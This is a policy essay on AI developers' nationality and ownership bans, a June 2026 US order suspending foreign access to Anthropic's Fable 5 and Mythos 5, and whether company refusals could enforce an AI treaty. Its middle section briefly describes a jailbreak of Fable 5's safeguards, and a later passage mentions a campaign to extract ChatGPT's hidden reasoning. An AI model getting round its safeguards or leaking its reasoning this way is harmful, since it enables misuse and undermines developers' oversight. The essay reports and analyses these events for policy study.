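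A foreign subsidiary of Tencent could not use Claude to debug its software, even though the US Commerce Department had approved Tencent to buy chips that can train AI models. Anthropic's ban worked against the government's policy of controlled trade. The conflict was more in principle than in practice, because none of the approved chips had shipped by May and Nvidia later said it had stopped shipping that type of chip to China.

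The US government's policy was inconsistent, since Commerce approved sales to companies that the Pentagon linked to the Chinese military. A developer's ban can't complement both departments' policies. The difference is likely to be sharpest during trade talks, because governments can give up a restriction in return for something they want, as the United States did with the Affiliates Rule.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

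In June 2026 the government went further than Anthropic wanted. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5, a version of its most advanced model, Mythos 5, with extra safeguards for public use. According to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), a researcher at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way around those safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about it. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

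David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. He said that the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that the government acted only as a last resort (quoted in Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

On 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, whether in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. The definition in the export rules exempts lawful permanent residents but includes companies incorporated abroad, so the order covered a bank in Toronto as well as a military laboratory in Beijing.

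The order was aimed at foreigners, but Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that night, including Americans. Its other models stayed available, including to foreign users in supported countries. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, by several accounts, the order was the first export control aimed at specific AI models.

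In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow and essentially involved asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt the release of new frontier models.

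If Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, removing Fable did little to protect anyone from that technique. Anthropic had a strong interest in playing down the problem, but the government published no evidence that would settle the dispute. Rozenshtein also reports that the government had no plans to apply similar controls to other models with comparable hacking abilities. This made the order look selective, especially since the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February.

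#### The legal basis

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop American companies from supplying chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. But an order covering all foreign nationals was unprecedented.

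Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. The letter cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by a group of countries that includes China, Russia and Venezuela, although the order also applied to Canadians and Japanese. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. As the Harvard Law Review points out, neither provision establishes that using a hosted model is an export.

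The Commerce Department can treat the release of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. This rule plausibly covers a foreign engineer at Anthropic who works directly with the model's weights. The rule is much harder to apply to a customer who types a question and reads the answer, because the department's Bureau of Industry and Security has written that potential access alone is not a release of technology.

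Commerce could reply that customers can copy a model's abilities through distillation. The Harvard essay compares this to recovering source code, which programmers write, from object code, which computers run. Engineers can sometimes do this, yet the rules exclude object code from deemed exports. The comparison supports Anthropic's position, but Anthropic's own complaints of large-scale copying through distillation strengthen Commerce's reply.

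Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory. A model's answer might itself count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to build something that export rules cover, such as certain hacking tools. Commerce could then restrict those answers, but it would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block them to justify banning all foreign use.

Legion Legaltech, a company affected by the shutdown, challenged the order in a federal court in Washington on 23 June. Commerce lifted the order a week later, so the case may end without a ruling on whether access to a hosted model is an export.

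#### How Commerce lifted the order

On 26 June Commerce relaxed the order to let a list of trusted companies and agencies use Mythos 5, as well as their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. On 30 June it wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model. This ended what Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) describes as an 18-day standoff. Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day.

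In return, Anthropic agreed to do more to find and fix security risks, to work with government officials on security for future models, and to notify them of malicious activity, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*. Commerce reserved the right to require licences again if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

### From private choice to state command

Before June 2026, Anthropic reported malicious activity to the authorities but chose which cases to report. This changed after the order, without a new law from Congress. Anthropic had promised to report malicious activity, and Commerce could require licences again if it broke that promise.

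The government's June order excluded people by nationality, whereas Anthropic's rule excludes customers based on who owns their employer. Under Anthropic's rule, a Chinese programmer at an independent company in Amsterdam may use Claude, but the June order would have barred her and her Dutch colleagues from Fable. A developer that agrees to exclude some customers for security reasons therefore can't assume that the state will accept the same limits.

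If Anthropic had checked each user's nationality and residence status, it could have kept both models running for Americans after the order. But such checks would make it easier for a government to issue another order, because fewer domestic users would lose access and complain. They would also require Anthropic to collect and protect sensitive information about millions of people who had done nothing suspicious.

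R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. This is a good objection to controls on software that anyone can copy, but it is less convincing for a hosted model, because the developer's servers are a chokepoint. Anthropic switched both models off within hours, although switching them off only for the people the order named was harder.

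In its objection, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent and fair process set out in law and based on technical facts. Anthropic's own customers could make a similar complaint, since it can suspend a consumer's account without notice or a detailed explanation. The case for requiring a formal process is stronger for the government, because a customer who loses Claude can use another company's model, while a developer blocked by the government has no similar alternative. But the case for requiring a formal process from developers grows when they close accounts at the government's request.

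The White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). This was not an order, but it was harder to refuse because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI said that this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default.

### Laws on remote access and customer checks

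Congress has considered giving Commerce clearer authority over remote access. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, but the Senate would also have to pass it. The bill would let BIS require licences for remote access to controlled items and punish violations. Crowell & Moring says the bill responds mainly to Chinese companies that use advanced chips through data centres abroad.

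Rozenshtein argues against the June order that the House would hardly have needed this bill if Commerce's authority over remote access had been clear. The bill covers remote access only to controlled items, so Commerce would probably have to control a model such as Claude before it could require a licence for remote use. A Biden administration rule would have controlled the weights of some advanced models, but the Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025.

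*America needs an artificial intelligence coalition, not an AI fortress* (2026), an opinion column in The Blaze, argues that the law should treat hosted access more leniently than a transfer of weights because a developer can monitor hosted use. The distinction makes sense when the customer is a hospital or a payroll firm, but is weaker when the customer is an AI laboratory that collects the model's answers for distillation.

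Another bill, the Cloud Security Act, would rely more on companies' cooperation. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced it on 26 June 2026 to stop China from renting chips it is not allowed to buy. It would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). A provider could therefore stay silent to keep a customer.

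In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a stricter approach, which would have required American cloud companies to verify the identities of foreign customers who rented computing infrastructure and to report some of those who trained large AI models. The proposal covered customers who run their own software on rented computers, not people who send questions to a hosted model. Sanctions law also gives developers a reason to investigate their customers, but it doesn't prescribe a single method.

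On 16 November 2026, Commerce issued an interim rule to address Chinese AI developers' use of restricted chips through overseas data centres. The rule concerns the computing power needed to build and run models. It could affect a Chinese laboratory that trains its own model in Malaysia, but that is a separate matter from the laboratory opening a Claude account.

Lawmakers were also trying to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill in late November. One proposal, a revised AI OVERWATCH Act, would put the most advanced chips off limits to China for good, whether it tried to buy them or to use them remotely. Lau and colleagues report that House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions, but Congress had not settled the final text by 1 December. Bills that don't become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

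## Whether company bans could enforce an AI treaty

No treaty limiting frontier AI was in force at the start of December 2026. The developers' bans instead serve their own policies and, to a large extent, US policy. When Anthropic announced its ownership rule, it wrote that AI companies should make sure the technology serves "US and allied strategic interests". China would be unlikely to accept a company with that aim as a neutral enforcer.

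Developers could still use the same tools to enforce a treaty. If countries agreed to cap the computing power used to train a model, developers could refuse to serve any company that exceeded the cap, even if no law required them to. The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and doesn't create such a cap.

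### What the United States and China have agreed

President Trump and President Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also created a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November; "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

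None of this limits what either country may build. The incident channel was not yet working in mid-November, and contact still depended largely on senior officials calling each other, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The Tribune's opinion column *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* objects that the two governments have no shared definition of an AI incident, so neither knows what it must report.

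The closest thing to an obligation came from the leaders' November meeting in Shenzhen. Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Developers would be poorly placed to do so, because an army would probably run military AI on its own computers.

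After the trip, Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" on AI, but he gave no details of their content or timing, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Trump has also declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. AI100, a long-running Stanford University study of AI, concluded that rules on AI risks are possible only if the United States and China cooperate, according to Kommersant's *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* ("Five-year cycle of AI safety talks brought no progress", 2026).

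In September, 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the European Union called for the UN to consider a body that would set standards for AI and verify compliance. The Tribune notes that neither the United States nor China signed.

### What voluntary enforcement needs

Companies could help enforce a treaty only if four conditions held. The countries would need to agree on an obligation, and someone they trusted would have to establish who had broken it. Enough suppliers would have to deny service to the violator to hurt it, and the violator would need a way to regain service by complying. The table compares these conditions with Anthropic's ownership rule and with developers' practice of closing accounts for misuse or distillation.

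| Condition | Ownership rule | Closures for misuse or distillation |
|---|---|---|
| An agreed obligation | Anthropic wrote the rule alone | Each developer writes its own rules |
| A trusted finding of breach | None needed, because ownership is enough | The developer's own investigators decide |
| Enough suppliers | No other frontier developer is known to have such a rule | Developers share some findings but decide separately |
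| A penalty that hurts | Small for a company that can use a rival's model | Depends on how easily the user can open new accounts or switch models |
| A way back | A new owner, or a change to Anthropic's country list | An appeal, but no published steps for readmission |

An obligation has to be precise enough for an outsider to tell whether a company broke it. "Train no model with more than a stated number of operations" is precise enough if inspectors can count the operations, but "Develop AI responsibly" is too vague. Developers' bans on distillation are fairly precise, but the accused laboratories never agreed to them as a common standard.

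The greatest weakness of the current bans is that developers decide for themselves whether a breach has occurred. Even if all their accusations of distillation are accurate, China cannot check them and has good reason to suspect accusers that compete with Chinese laboratories. A treaty could give that decision to inspectors from several countries, and developers would then act on the inspectors' findings.

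The terms for restoring access matter because a penalty that never ends gives the violator no reason to stop. Suppose a laboratory exceeds the cap, and the developers promise to restore its access 90 days after it deletes the model and admits inspectors. The laboratory can then compare what it would lose by complying with what it would gain from renewed access. It can't make that comparison if the developers only reserve the right to reconsider, as they do in their current contracts.

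The main strength of the current system is that developers can close accounts quickly. Under a treaty, that would help only after inspectors found a violation, which might take them months.

### Why a ban by nationality weakens a treaty

A treaty capping AI training would need China's signature, because China has the strongest AI laboratories outside the United States. But Anthropic can't threaten to cut off a Chinese laboratory's access to Claude for breaking the treaty, because its rules already prohibit that access.

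Suppose a laboratory gains *G* from exceeding the cap, loses *L* if its suppliers refuse it, and expects this refusal with probability *p*. If it cares only about money, the penalty deters it only when *p* × *L* is greater than *G*. A developer that excludes the laboratory anyway adds nothing to *L*, and better inspections can't change this.

Some excluded companies secretly use American models, as Ant Financial did through Singapore. A developer that discovered them would cut off their access whether or not they had complied with the treaty, so the risk of losing access encourages them to hide their use better rather than to comply.

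The ban also makes the treaty less attractive to China. Chinese officials would be asking their laboratories to accept a cap while American developers kept refusing them as customers. China has already objected to arrangements of this kind. In a November declaration, the United States and nine partners promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. Asked about it, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman said China opposed closed and exclusive groupings in AI, VOA reported.

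China might sign a treaty anyway, because a cap would also bind American laboratories, and slowing them could matter more to China than access to Claude. The Chinese government might not want Chinese companies to use Claude at home, because its rules set security and content requirements for generative AI services offered to the public there. Access would matter more to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, which don't operate under those rules. The ownership rule is therefore an obstacle to a treaty, though probably not the largest one.

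### Refusing violators instead

Developers could instead refuse to sell to companies that break the treaty, wherever their owners live. A Chinese laboratory could then buy access as long as it stayed within the cap. It would lose that access if it exceeded the cap, as would a laboratory in California, so both would have a reason to comply.

OpenAI's distillation policy, in force since 20 November 2026, has a similar structure. According to Infobae, it forbids customers to use ChatGPT's answers to train competing models, and also covers anyone who commissions this work or does it for someone else. A laboratory can't avoid the rule by hiring a contractor. A treaty rule would need the same reach, because a company could pay someone else to carry out a forbidden training run.

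However, OpenAI would find it much harder to detect a training run that breaks the treaty than to detect distillation on its own servers. A run in another company's data centre leaves no trace in ChatGPT, so OpenAI would have to rely on inspectors or on companies that supply computing power. It would also have to act on their findings against American customers and business partners, which could be the hardest test of its neutrality.

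#### The case for keeping ownership rules

A treaty on AI training would not resolve Anthropic's concern about state pressure on Chinese companies, because it would not cover espionage. A developer could reasonably continue to refuse service to an army's software supplier after the treaty was signed.

Refusing violators also requires an ownership test. Otherwise, a laboratory that lost its access could open a subsidiary in Dubai and sign up again. Developers would need to refuse every company the violator controlled, but not every company from the same country.

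Anthropic could keep a narrower version of its ownership rule for its most dangerous capabilities and open ordinary services to companies from countries that comply with the treaty. This would be difficult under its current policy because the rule depends on the list of supported regions. Adding China to that list would lift the ban on nearly all Chinese companies, including those that work for the army. A separate certificate for companies that pass inspection would let Anthropic distinguish between Chinese companies, but it would burden only them unless Anthropic also required it of American ones.

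### A laboratory that evades the limit

Suppose a treaty caps the computing power for a single training run, and developers have replaced their ownership bans with a promise to refuse customers who violate the treaty. A laboratory in Shenzhen, which has therefore been using American models lawfully, then uses 1.5 times the permitted computing power in a training run.

A laboratory using 1.5 times the computing power a treaty permitted could hide the excess by dividing the work between countries. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented data centres abroad by the end of 2027, and another 7% from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. If the laboratory used the same mix, about 60% of its computing power would come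 from lawful chips in China. Inspectors who counted only those chips would find about 90% of the permitted amount (60% of 1.5) and conclude that the laboratory had complied.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that other inspectors find the rental records and the developers act on them. Suppose also that access to the best American models is worth $100 million a year to the laboratory, and exceeding the cap is worth $30 million. To deter the laboratory, the penalty must then cost it more than $60 million a year. The table shows how much it would lose under different refusals of service, using invented values for the models it could still use.

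| Who refuses the laboratory | What it can still use | Value per year | Loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One US developer | Another closed US model | $95 million | $5 million |
| All US developers of closed models | Chinese models, hosted or downloaded | $80 million | $20 million |
| Chinese developers too, though they still publish open weights | New open-weight models on its own computers | $78 million | $22 million |
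| Chinese developers too, and nobody publishes new open weights | Models it has already downloaded | $65 million | $35 million |

If one American developer refuses the laboratory, its engineers may need a few weeks to adapt their software to a rival model. If all of them refuse, the laboratory has to use models that trail the best closed ones by some months. Free-riding and competition law both make a joint refusal difficult, and even a successful one would cost the laboratory much less than $60 million.

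Chinese participation adds little as long as Chinese developers publish their weights, because the laboratory can still download their new models. To prevent that, developers everywhere would have to stop publishing weights, which would harm thousands of companies that had done nothing wrong. The laboratory would also still have the model it trained unlawfully, and if that model is better than the alternatives in the table, the laboratory would lose even less.

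Chinese developers would also need their government's consent. China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 forbids organisations to carry out foreign states' discriminatory measures against Chinese companies and lets injured companies sue. Alibaba could more safely act on a finding from a treaty body China belonged to than on a request from the US government.

Suppliers of computing power could do more damage. If the companies that rent computers to the laboratory abroad also stopped serving it, and this cost it another $45 million a year, it would lose $65 million in total even without Chinese participation, which would be just enough to deter it. These figures are invented, but an AI laboratory will usually depend more on computing power than on a competitor's model.

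US policy has already weakened this threat. The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres whether or not they respect any limit on training. If that rule stayed in force after a treaty, it would make cheating harder, but suppliers could not threaten to cut off computing power that the laboratory had already lost.

### When a company's breach is the state's

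China would not automatically be responsible for the laboratory's breach. The usual guide to such questions is a set of articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts often rely on them. Under the articles, a state is not responsible for a private company's conduct unless something specific links that conduct to the state.

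Article 5 covers a company that uses governmental powers given to it by law, such as a private firm that runs prisons. Article 8 covers a company that acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Under Article 11, a state also becomes responsible if it acknowledges private conduct and adopts it as its own. The International Court of Justice applied this idea in 1980, when it held Iran responsible for the continued occupation of the US embassy in Tehran after Iran's leaders endorsed it.

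The test for control is strict. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the same court found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the Contra rebels but was not responsible for their violations of the laws of war, because it hadn't controlled the operations in which the violations occurred. The Commission's commentary adds that owning a company does not by itself make a state responsible for the company's conduct. A Chinese ministry could therefore own 60% of the Shenzhen laboratory without being responsible for its training run, because the articles require that the state actually directed the conduct. The same stake would be enough for Anthropic to refuse the laboratory, because Anthropic's test is whether the state could put pressure on the company.

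A treaty can avoid most of this difficulty by requiring each state to prevent excessive training on its territory. China would then break the treaty if it failed to take the required steps, even if the laboratory acted alone and in secret. The dispute would be about whether China had inspected its data centres properly, which is easier to prove than the existence of a hidden instruction. The treaty would need a separate duty to cover what Chinese companies do in Malaysia.

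#### Why countermeasures belong to states

If China did break the treaty, an injured state could take countermeasures, which are acts that would normally violate its own obligations but that the law permits in response to another state's breach. The United States might, for example, suspend a promise it had made to China in another agreement. It could do so only to bring China back into compliance, and it would normally have to ask China to comply and offer to negotiate first. The countermeasure would have to be proportionate and end once China complied.

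A company has no treaty obligations to suspend, so its refusal to sell isn't a countermeasure. Ordinary contract law generally lets a developer refuse a customer anyway, but the safeguards on countermeasures then don't apply. Anthropic doesn't have to respond proportionately to a Chinese company, offer to negotiate with it or guarantee that the refusal will end. A code for voluntary enforcement could include all three requirements.

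If the White House instructed Anthropic to refuse the Shenzhen laboratory, Article 8 could make the refusal an act of the United States. Washington would then have to defend the refusal under any trade agreement it affected, as a countermeasure or under a security exception. A government that wants to call enforcement voluntary therefore has to let developers decide for themselves, and some may decide to keep selling.

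### What draft agreements ask of companies

A draft treaty that researchers published in November 2025 would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, less than most estimates of what OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2022. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce the ban by tracking AI chips and verifying how their owners used them. The draft does not rely on developers volunteering to turn customers away. It puts the duties on governments, which would have to bind companies through domestic law. The researchers acknowledge that this would impose costs on industry and financial markets.

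In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a plan that would reward compliance more directly. An international organisation would certify countries whose regulation of AI met its standards. Member countries would refuse imports that depended on AI from uncertified countries and restrict exports of specialised AI inputs to them. Chinese companies would gain access to these markets and inputs once China was certified, so companies that wanted to trade would support China's regulators. But a careful company would be penalised if its government failed. Developers could copy the plan by tying their lists of supported regions to certification.

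The Council of Europe's convention, whose text is already finished, treats companies more loosely. It applies to public authorities and private companies acting for them. Each country must also address the risks from other private companies, but may choose whether to apply the convention's obligations to them or take other measures. Two countries could therefore both comply while placing different duties on the same developer.

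Under all these texts, governments or international bodies decide whether a breach has occurred. A developer's records could still serve as evidence. For example, if a laboratory asked Claude for help coordinating a training run across four countries, Anthropic might notice before inspectors did. Treaty drafters would have to decide whether Anthropic must report the request and what it may disclose about its customer.

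### Screening by gene-synthesis companies

Companies that make DNA to order voluntarily refuse some customers. Five of them founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009. Its members compare each ordered sequence with a database of dangerous organisms, check who the customer is, and ask an expert to review suspicious orders. The consortium has estimated that its members hold about 80% of the world's gene-synthesis capacity.

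High coverage has not prevented evasion. In 2023, Rey Edison and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 filled the orders. The researchers had permission for the test, but a determined attacker could have used similar disguises.

Even good screening can fail when a customer can try many suppliers. If each of *n* suppliers independently refuses a dangerous order with probability *r*, the chance that at least one accepts it is 1 − *r*<sup>*n*</sup>. If each refuses 90% of the time, this chance is 41% with five suppliers and about 98% with 38. Few developers offer closed frontier models, which lowers this chance, but each reseller and gateway gives a violator another supplier to try.

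The US government has tried to reward DNA suppliers that screen orders. In 2024 it issued a framework under which federally funded researchers would buy DNA only from them, but a new administration ordered a revision the following year. A similar purchasing rule could help an AI developer recover the money it lost by refusing to serve violators.

The consortium also shows that Chinese participation is possible when the rule concerns conduct. GenScript, which has large operations in Nanjing, helped found it. A company there can refuse an order for smallpox DNA without taking sides between China and the United States.

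The comparison fails because a DNA supplier checks whether the product it is about to ship is dangerous. The laboratory in Shenzhen might ask Claude only for help with payroll software, so a developer could inspect every request and still not learn about the forbidden training run. DNA suppliers also screen to prevent harm from a particular order, not to punish a customer for something it did elsewhere. Open-weight models, however, are partly equivalent to benchtop machines, which let a laboratory make short pieces of DNA without placing an order.

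### Corporate withdrawals from Russia

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, many foreign companies withdrew or reduced their business there. Researchers at Yale University counted more than 1,000 that had announced cuts beyond what sanctions required. But Simon Evenett and Niccolò Pisani, two economists in Switzerland, found that only about 120 (8.5%) of 1,404 companies from the European Union and the G7 countries had sold or closed at least one Russian subsidiary by late November 2022.

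The two counts measure different things, because a company can stop advertising or new investment and still keep its factory. Voluntary enforcement of an AI treaty could have the same problem, since a count of developers' announcements could show wide participation while violators kept most of their access.

Leaving Russia was also expensive for companies with large investments there. Reuters calculated in March 2024 that foreign companies had lost more than $107 billion in write-downs and revenue. Visa had earned about 4% of its revenue in Russia before it suspended operations there. Companies therefore sometimes accept losses close to the 5–7% of revenue that Anthropic received from customers it later judged to be violators.

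After Visa left Russia, Visa cards issued by Russian banks still worked in Russian shops because a domestic system processed the payments. Russians mainly lost the ability to use these cards abroad and on foreign websites. Chinese AI models could similarly reduce the effect of American developers' refusal to serve customers.

Companies' withdrawals from Russia did not end the war in Ukraine. The Russian economy shrank by 1% to 2% in 2022 and grew by more than 3% in 2023, but military spending and oil exports also affected these figures. Governments imposed sanctions at the same time, so nobody can say how much of the damage came from companies' own choices.

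Russia's invasion was also much easier to establish than a hidden training run, and companies did not need inspectors to confirm it. On 2 March 2022, 141 countries voted in the UN General Assembly to condemn it, and five voted against. Many companies also faced banking restrictions and pressure from customers, so their withdrawals were only partly voluntary. An AI developer would lose less by leaving a market than a carmaker with a factory there would, since the developer's model runs on servers elsewhere.

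Few of the companies that left Russia said what it would have to do to bring them back. McDonald's and Renault kept options to buy back their Russian businesses, but these options had a deadline and did not require the war to end. Developers that wanted a laboratory to comply with a treaty would have to state their conditions much more clearly.

### What the Forum and the White House accord provide

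The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that leading AI developers support, already gives its members a way to share warnings. Its members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories of information: weaknesses in models, threats, and dangerous capabilities. Information about threats can include possible attackers, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*. By the Forum's own assessment in that update, members have successfully shared information in all three categories. Infobae reports that OpenAI used the Forum to tell other developers about the campaign to extract ChatGPT's hidden reasoning.

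The Forum could therefore help spread the news that a company had broken a treaty. But the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the sharing as voluntary, and nothing in the public descriptions requires members to refuse service to the companies they learn about. Sharing with governments is also voluntary, and the Frontier Model Forum (2026) has called for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage it. A developer that fears a lawsuit may hesitate to name a customer.

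The Forum's members in June 2026 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to its director's testimony to Congress (Meserole, 2026). All six are American. Three are among the largest sellers of cloud computing, so the Forum could reach some of the suppliers whose refusal to sell would hurt a laboratory most.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has different members and a different purpose. It is a voluntary agreement that Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company is to monitor its own models, make an internal team responsible for checking the controls, hire an outside evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the work.

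These promises concern the companies' own safety practices. They don't require a signatory to refuse to serve a foreign company that trains too large a model, or to find out whether one has. The accord also doesn't create a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. One company could therefore pass a much less strict audit than another.

Parts of the accord could still be useful. The signatories promised to meet regularly to set standards, and they could use those meetings to discuss how to respond to a treaty body's findings, within the limits of competition law. Outside evaluators could check whether a developer had closed a violator's accounts, which its competitors cannot see. Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips, also signed. But no Chinese developer belongs to the Forum or signed the accord, and the US–China dialogue includes only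 governments. American and Chinese developers would therefore need another place to agree on whom to refuse.
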